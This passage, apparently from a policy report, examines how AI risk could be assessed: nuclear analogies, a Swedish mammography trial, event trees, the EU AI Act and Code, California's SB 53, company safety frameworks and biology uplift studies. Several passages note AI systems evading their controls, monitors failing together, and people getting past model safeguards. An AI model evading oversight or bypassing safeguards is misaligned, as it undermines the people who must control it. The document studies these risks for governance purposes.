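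Nobody can average these columns into a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are in effect a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend paying less attention to the outcome than to how people formed beliefs and made decisions. Ord has slightly more to compare, because five powers tried to build the bomb during the war and failed or succeeded at different steps. Even so, he suggests treating the history as another traveller's account of "a nearby land" rather than as a map.

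The worse problem is that people can choose the cases that suit their argument. People have used nuclear history to argue for both treaties and crash programmes, and anyone who wants scientists to regulate themselves can cite Asilomar. An honest method would be to decide first what counts as a relevant case, then gather all of them, including false alarms, and count the outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, has started by listing early efforts against new dangers and assessing how closely each one fits, but it has not yet worked out how many succeeded.

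The historical record also has a survivorship bias, because nobody would be here to record a technology that had ended civilisation. Makrehchi correctly observes that no past technology brought a complete break with history, and that societies eventually absorbed even nuclear weapons, but this bias limits what we can infer from that.

Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy often fail to address each other's arguments. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities and would rather learn from agreements that restrain behaviour, such as the US-Soviet deal to prevent naval incidents or the 2015 US-Chinese pledge against stealing trade secrets by hacking. Yet they also want the US and China to share AI safety technology, as the Americans once shared electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviets, which is how Hatz recommends using the nuclear analogy. *Cold War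 to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, defends the analogy without calling for a revival of the Baruch Plan. It takes the plan's failure as proof that states strongly resist giving up sovereignty, and the later US-Soviet arms treaties as proof that bitter rivals can still make a deal.

The disagreement about deterrence is sharper. Once a country can strike back after any attack, further warheads add little, so the superpowers reached a point where they could stop building more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, likewise denies that a balance of power will produce one. If they are right, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would be much less stable than the nuclear deterrence it imitates, because each side would always gain something by advancing further.

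## How medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants are assessed

There are only a few historical cases to compare with AI. Regulators have better evidence when they approve a medical device, an airliner or a reactor, because engineers can test the product or at least its parts. Bengio's proposal to license AI would require similar assessments, so it matters whether these methods work on AI.

### From intended purpose to monitoring after sale

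A product-safety assessment tests whether one product, used for its stated purpose, is acceptably safe. For software that helps radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images that show breast cancer, it would go roughly like this:

1. The maker states the intended purpose, which here is to help radiologists find cancer in routine screening.
2. Assessors list the hazards. The software might miss a tumour, or it might flag healthy tissue and send a woman for a needless biopsy.
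3. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. The maker adds controls, such as a rule that a radiologist must still look at every image.
5. Assessors weigh the remaining risk against the benefit.
6. A regulator approves the product for that purpose, or refuses.
7. The maker and the regulator monitor the product after sale, and the regulator can withdraw it.

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis to identify hazards and assess their likelihood. They consider how each component could fail and what would follow, and may then rank the failures, placing those that are more severe, more frequent or harder to detect higher. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other standard techniques.

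Assessors can't tell which results count as failures until someone states what a product is for, so every later step depends on the intended purpose. The EU's AI Act adopted this principle from product-safety law.

### A trial of 106,000 women

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a large test of such software in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The product, Transpara, has US approval and the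 EU's CE mark, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard practice, and its protocol defined "much worse" as 20% more interval cancers.

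| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. It does make a rise of 20% unlikely, so the software narrowly passed. The rise in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant.

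Screening that finds more cancers can also find harmless ones that never needed treatment. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers were probably not harmless, because most were small but invasive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, a considerable gain in a profession that is short of staff.

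The 20% margin is a judgement about what patients should tolerate. It would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women. Statistics can show whether the software stays within the margin only after someone has chosen it.

Several things made such a clear verdict possible. The software had one task and a known population, since Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening. Doctors could count the harm within about two years and compare it with the harm from an accepted practice. One woman's result had no effect on another's, so the two groups stayed separate. Tumours also don't adapt to the software to avoid detection.

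Even so, two years of follow-up could not detect every kind of harm. A product that had passed its test could still lead to the loss of skill that Rohde describes if hospitals train fewer radiologists because there is less for them to read.

### Accidents too rare to count

Nuclear engineers cannot build enough reactors to measure how often one melts down, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They break a rare accident into more common events, estimate how often each happens, and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale example.

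Engineers use diagrams called event trees and fault trees to analyse how accidents could happen. An event tree starts with a fault and branches depending on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years on average, or 0.01 times a year. Two safeguards can prevent an accident, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree has three possible endings:

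| Ending | Times a year, if the safeguards are independent | Times a year, if the second fails 1 time in 10 once the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard works | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| The first fails and the second works | 0.000099 | 0.00009 |
| Both fail, causing an accident | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

If the safeguards are independent, the frequency of an accident is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in a million years. If the second safeguard fails 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, the frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or once in 100,000 years, which is ten times as often.

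Testing each safeguard separately might not reveal whether they tend to fail together. The second could still fail only 1 time in 100 overall, but mostly when the first fails too. This could happen if both rely on the same power supply. Seemingly separate power sources can also fail because of a single event. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the emergency generators.

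### How safe is safe enough

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. US regulators expect nuclear plant operators to keep each reactor's yearly risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. If the accident in the pipe example were a large release, its risk would be at the limit with independent safeguards and ten times the limit with linked ones.

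Accidents can still happen under these limits. If each of the world's roughly 400 working reactors had a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of core damage, it would occur at one of them about every 25 years.

The US limit on aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) converts this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer could prove by flying that an aircraft meets this limit, because 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Manufacturers instead rely on the known failure rates of parts and on analysis of how the parts work together.

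Other regulators rely less on fixed numbers. British nuclear operators must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Medicines regulators weigh side effects against benefits both before and after a drug goes on sale. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine estimates of probability with guarantees against the worst events. A reactor, for instance, may have to survive the loss of any single safeguard, however unlikely.

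These assessments don't work if manufacturers hide what they know. After two Boeing airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, investigators found that Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks.

Behrens and Özcan found that the biggest difference is who sets the limits. In the four older industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, makers must prove they stay within it, and inspectors keep checking. As of October 2024, AI companies set their own limits, mostly in words, and largely checked their own compliance. Newer laws require some developers to assess their risks, but Jackson and colleagues note that these laws mostly leave the method undefined.

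### The same steps for a general-purpose model

If a government took over setting the limits, its assessors would have to work through the seven steps, and they would have trouble with the first.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model drafts letters, writes a bank's software and answers questions about a rash. A purpose as broad as "assisting users" would not tell an assessor what counts as a failure, since a persuasive letter is useful when a charity sends it and dangerous when a fraudster does. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) separates harms of incompetence, such as a wrong medical dose, from harms of competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack. Improving the model reduces the first kind and can increase the second.

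The users of a general-purpose model are just as varied. They include children, surgeons and criminals, whereas the Swedish trial involved trained radiologists and women in a known age range. Researchers also can't easily find a comparison group, because people who never use AI still receive AI-written spam and compete for jobs with people who use it.

Attackers make it hard to estimate likelihoods. If a safeguard blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker does better by learning from each failure, as Touzet and colleagues point out in the case of phishing. Unlike a valve's failure rate, a safeguard's can also jump suddenly, because anyone who finds a wording that works can publish it. The safeguard may then fail almost every time until the developer fixes it.

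Another difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that the AI system may find ways around its controls. They compare assessing it to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Engineers know how often pumps fail because thousands of pumps have run for decades. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each update. A chatbot that a billion people use for an hour a week accumulates three billion hours of use in three weeks, which helps to reveal common errors. But hours spent on recipes are almost no evidence of whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer may replace the model within months.

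Records of real attacks are also incomplete. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

AI controls raise the same problem as the reactor's two safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests and have a second model watch for any that get through. If both models had the same training, a trick that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption is laborious, because a risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked.

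The remaining risk is hard to judge because harms can add up across products. If hiring software wrongly rejects 1 in 10 qualified applicants, a qualified applicant to five firms that use unrelated software with this error rate has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If the firms all use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. An assessor looking at one firm would find a 10% error rate in both cases and might reasonably approve the software. Being shut out of a whole industry is much worse than missing out on one job, but that harm doesn't appear in any single firm's assessment.

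All of these problems also affect approval and monitoring, and a regulator can't recall a model once its weights are public. As a result, nobody can yet quantify AI's risk with anything like the confidence that engineers have in their own risk figures, though this does not make AI more dangerous than a reactor.

### Attempts to adapt the method

Wisakanto and colleagues have built a workbook that keeps the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but asks for much less precision. Assessors go through a model's abilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. They then trace the steps from the model to the harm, both forwards and backwards. In a simple case of misuse:

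chance of harm = chance that the model has the ability × chance that someone then misuses it × chance that the misuse then causes harm

The word "then" means that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened, which is how an event tree deals with linked failures. Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity bands.

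The workbook reports the highest risk it finds in each area rather than an average. This avoids the flaw in Tucker's averages, which let easy access outweigh destructive power. However, a thousand moderate harms score no higher than one of them unless an assessor thinks to describe their total as a separate scenario. The workbook prompts assessors to consider how small harms accumulate and spread between similar systems, but this doesn't ensure that they estimate the total well. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this sort of imprecision and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

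*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to put numbers on risk in the narrower field of cyberattacks. Its six steps start from past attacks and then add AI's uplift, which is how much better attackers do with AI than with the tools they already had. Experts use test scores to estimate that uplift, and a computer simulation turns their estimates into a range for the yearly damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the companion study on cyberattacks considers the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. These factors multiply, so a 50% rise in each would increase the expected damage about fivefold.

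Jackson and several of her co-authors have proposed a different approach based on Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. A network can represent linked safeguards directly, but it needs many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

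Even rough figures can show which step in an attack is most worth blocking, but researchers have so far applied the more precise methods mainly to attacks, in which someone intends harm and the steps follow in order. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, also consider some ways of losing control of AI, but explicitly exclude labour displacement.

### Roel Dobbe's case for system safety

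Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks much of this work examines the wrong thing. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) replies to that year's Safety Report, which he says treats safety mainly as a property of models. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that considers equipment together with the people, rules and organisations around it. Nancy Leveson, its best-known theorist, has long warned engineers not to confuse safety with reliability.

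Dobbe gives two examples of how reliability differs from safety. Facial recognition can be highly reliable and still help a government persecute a minority, and making the model more reliable would not fix that. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to handle sudden changes, so a more reliable model may not be necessary.

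The Swedish trial supports his view. It tested software that sorted the images together with radiologists who made the decisions, so its results apply to the combination. The same software might do worse in a clinic where tired staff accepted every suggestion. A hospital could test a general-purpose model in the same way if it gave the model one job and kept the procedure around it fixed.

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Physical materials limit what a machine can do, but designers can keep adding functions to software until nobody understands what it should or shouldn't do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe regards large AI models as its extreme case. Where a mistake could be very harmful, he would often prefer a simpler system built for the task.

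This is sensible advice for a hospital or an air-traffic centre. Dobbe's claim that nobody can say anything about safety without knowing the context is less convincing. If a model could not help design a pathogen, even with better tools and determined users, it would be safe in that respect wherever it was used. Such an inability is hard to prove but worth testing for, particularly before a developer releases the weights to people whose circumstances it will never know.

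System safety also works best when someone is in charge of the system. A hospital can retrain its staff, and an airline can change its procedures. When thousands of firms replace workers with AI, the relevant system is the labour market, and an analyst following Dobbe's approach would rightly include it. But no one operates the labour market, so a regulator can't ask anyone to prove that it is safe.

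## What regulators and AI companies count as a societal risk

Several laws and company policies require AI developers to check for certain dangers before they release a model. Their lists of dangers are better evidence of what developers check for than of how dangerous AI is, since a list may omit a harm only because it is hard to measure or another law covers it.

### A product-safety law that also protects rights

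The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. The product-safety part classifies AI by the purpose its maker intends. AI for hiring, education, policing or the courts counts as high-risk, as does AI that keeps a medical device or an aircraft safe. The rights part widens the range of harms covered, so the maker of hiring software has to consider discrimination as well as injury.

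The two traditions are hard to combine. Product assessors weigh risk against benefit, but if hiring software rejects a woman because of her sex, she has a complaint however well the software treats everyone else. Almada and Petit warn that the combination can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the traditions.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act has separate rules for such models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this group. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to "public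 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

Mass unemployment would surely affect society as a whole. It is less clear whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities, because ordinary models may be good enough to replace clerks.

The Act's definitions can also miss a more familiar danger, biological attack. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards such an attack easier, although researchers disagree about how much such tools would help in practice. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, and training it took about ten times the computing threshold for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines. But the guidelines' criteria also include generating language, and ESM3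 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

### From five types of risk to four

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers don't have to sign it, but it gives them a recognised way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code starts broadly. Appendix 1.1 repeats the five types of risk in Article 3(65), and its examples include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Appendix 1.4 then specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

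- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of the four risks, a signatory has to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also has to set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin.

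Signatories must also list other risks of the five types, taking into account past incidents and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. A risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Signatories must analyse any systemic risk they identify much as they would a CBRN risk, although they may use other criteria where tiers aren't suitable.

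Job loss could easily drop out at this stage. It belongs on the initial list as a threat to economic security, and it could spread through thousands of customers. But if last year's models can already replace many clerks, a developer can reasonably argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable models. The same argument applies to fake videos that weaken trust, because cheap older models can make them. Structural risks often depend on how many people use a technology, but the Code treats a risk's growth with a model's reach as only a contributing factor.

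### The negotiators' protest and the case for a short list

In March 2025, while the Code was still a draft, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. The draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators said they had never intended this and called it dangerous and undemocratic.

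The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether the strictest rules apply to a model with the question of which harms its developer must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether those rules apply. The negotiators thought that any developer subject to them should have to assess every type of harm that the Act names. They worried, for instance, about a developer that adopted extreme political positions or made it easier for a foreign power to interfere in elections.

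The final Code partly meets their objection, because signatories must now consider all five types of risk before they set any aside. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the legal question, but the drafters have a decent defence, because the phrase about high-impact capabilities appears in the definition of the risk as well as in the test for which models to cover.

There are also practical reasons for a short list. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the rules would bind only 5 to 15 companies. They feared that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A unit of that size could check whether a dozen companies had tested properly for four dangers, but if it had to review every possible social effect of hundreds of models, companies would probably send it a lot of boilerplate.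 Other EU laws also deal with privacy, discrimination and illegal content, so they may cover a harm missing from the list.

That last reason became weaker in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Those for AI in products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a hiring system already on sale by the December 2027 deadline will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Until then, existing privacy and equality laws still apply to hiring software.

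The Omnibus also tightened some rules. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office has gained sole authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, which should make it easier to trace a harm in a product to the underlying model.

### California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

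California's law is much narrower. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

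- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose firms used AI to cut 100,000 jobs that each paid $50,000. Workers would lose $5 billion a year, five times the law's threshold for property damage. But the loss would not count, because it would not arise from a single incident in which the model did one of the three things in the definition. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model would not count either, because the model would be acting under human oversight.

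A narrow definition of catastrophic risk makes sense for a law about emergencies. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An emergency office could do little about a decline in wages over ten years. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

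### What scientists and developers examine

The International AI Safety Report can cover risks more freely, because its purpose is to summarise research, not to decide whether to release a model. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which were in the 2025 edition, but kept chapters on the labour market and human autonomy. The autonomy chapter considers whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to think critically and make informed choices. Manipulation also has its own chapter, but concentration of power and social trust do not.

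The three leading developers concentrate on sudden disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Slow harms with many causes will often fail this test, however large they become. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in April 2025, even though its recent models had reached "medium" risk.

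Manipulation has since returned, apparently because of the EU Code. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers the Code's four risks and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It has capability tiers for three of the risks but not for manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for all four, but the public document is a summary, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more.

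Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as exploratory. The framework covers structural risk only indirectly. Google monitors whether its models can speed up AI research, partly because faster research could make structural risks worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to dealing with concentration of power. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research fast enough to disrupt "the global balance of power". At the last threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the company's rules on how staff may use AI. These controls would make it harder to carry out the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, but Anthropic recommends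 them for the whole industry and says it can't commit to adopting them alone. It covers cyberattacks in a separate framework for California, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Bengio and colleagues | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Every signatory assesses it | Yes | Yes | All three |
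| Cyberattacks | Every signatory assesses it | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | All three |
| Loss of control | Every signatory assesses it | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Manipulation | Every signatory assesses it | No | Yes | Google has an exploratory threshold; OpenAI relies on monitoring |
| Jobs | Only if the developer judges it systemic | No | Yes | No threshold |
| Power | Only if the developer judges it systemic | No | No separate chapter | Anthropic and Google, through automated research |
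| Trust | Only if the developer judges it systemic | No | No separate chapter | No threshold |

The lists are not independent, so the agreement in the top three rows is weaker evidence than it seems that these are the worst dangers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both California's law and the EU's. Developers also commented on drafts of the Code, and OpenAI has now in turn copied categories and figures from the laws. A harm that the first company frameworks left out could therefore be missing from later lists even though nobody has shown that it is small.

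### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most companies use AI rather than build it, and they say even less about its effects on society. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, such as annual reports, for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people checked its work.

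Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%. The results for the top 100 vary widely by type of risk:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
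| Concentration of power | 0% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 0% |

The companies don't mention some risks that specialists consider serious. In a companion survey of 272 experts, concentration of power was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm by 2030. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe the experts expected a harm to be and how many companies mentioned it.

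A likelier explanation is that companies mention the risks that could cost them money, which would fit earlier research on corporate reporting. A discrimination lawsuit or a cyberattack can hurt a bank's profits, whereas replacing its clerks with AI may raise them. Similarly, 11 of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals.

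The study measures what companies say in public, so a company that never mentions unemployment may still be retraining its staff. It also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. Even so, an outsider relying on company reports would learn almost nothing about structural risk.

### Who could assess job loss and concentration of power

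Regulators could easily require developers to assess the risk to jobs, but developers would find it harder to say anything useful about it. A developer knows what its model can do, what it costs and roughly which tasks people give it, but usually can't see whether a customer used the time saved to dismiss staff or to take on more work.

A more basic problem is that no single developer causes the whole effect. Suppose three companies sell models that can each do the work of the same 90,000 clerks. If one company withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other two, and nearly all the jobs would still disappear. Each developer could truthfully report that its own release had eliminated almost no jobs, even though the three together had eliminated 90,000. Google already applies this kind of reasoning to misuse in its framework, where it says that a release probably adds little risk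 if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available.

A national statistics office can measure the total effect better than AI developers can, because it can follow employment and pay across the economy. But it lacks developers' detailed information about who uses AI for what. A law requiring developers to share usage figures with statisticians would therefore probably achieve more than one requiring each developer to forecast unemployment by itself.

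Developers can do more about the sudden kind of power grab. They can check which employees have access to a model without its usual safeguards, and let outsiders search the model for hidden loyalties. Developers are much less suited to judging whether they have become too powerful, since few companies would conclude that they had. Competition authorities make that judgement in other industries, but they mostly study markets, and competition does little to protect ordinary people's influence. Parliaments and courts could investigate a loss of that influence, although none of the laws and policies above assigns anyone the task.

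As a first step, the AI Office could ask signatories to take evidence on jobs or power seriously. This wouldn't require a new law, because signatories have to consider the information the Office sends them when they list possible risks. They would still decide whether such a risk counted as systemic, but they would find it harder to leave it out without a reason.

Saeri and colleagues also propose that every large company, including those that use AI, report on a few common risks and on others that depend on its industry and its role in AI. Their model is climate reporting. After Britain made listed companies disclose their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. A single firm's emissions hardly affect the climate, but a government can add up the reports of thousands of firms. It could also add up the jobs that firms have cut or left unfilled because of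 AI, although firms would find it much harder to identify those jobs than to measure the fuel they burn.

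## Experiments on AI help with biological and cyber attacks

Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear on nearly every official and company list of AI dangers, and they are easier to study by experiment than job loss. Researchers can give AI to some people and not to others, then compare how far each group gets. They use the difference to estimate how much AI adds to the danger that biology or computing already poses.

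### How an uplift study works

An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly give some volunteers AI and ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and give the rest only the ordinary tools. If volunteers could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick AI, and their success would make it look more useful than it is.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups attempt a substitute, usually a harmless task that requires similar skills. Graders then score the work without knowing who had AI. Uplift is the gap between the two groups' results, which researchers can give as a ratio or a difference. AI doubles the success rate if it raises it from 10% to 20% or from 0.1% to 0.2%, but in the second case only one more person in 1,000 succeeds.

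### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far.

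From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the steps a scientist takes to build a virus from its genetic code, but used a harmless virus.

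Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

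AI looks more helpful in the partial results. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

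The trial also provides evidence about tacit knowledge, which Tucker and Vogel thought would hold back amateurs. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because good technique is easier to show than to describe. Five novices finished the core tasks without AI, so a lack of tacit knowledge was already less of an obstacle. But they had a stocked laboratory and simplified tasks, and never had to combine the steps into one project.

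### Written problems and attack plans

AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, closer to three and a half times as high.

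Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that experts also took. On one of the eight tests, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference. Its value on the other tests may therefore have come partly from finding the right source. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of the people with AI reported no difficulty getting past its safeguards.

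*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study by Amazon's researchers on one of the company's unreleased models. The researchers had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used AI from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Each plan's score was based on four to six ratings by experts who did not know which plans had involved AI.

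Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and revised plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring scale. AI met this standard only for radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested. The biological plans showed no material uplift, even though the experts found expert-level instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted ones. The standard for finding material uplift is demanding, since a model that greatly helped people start a plan but not revise one would still pass.

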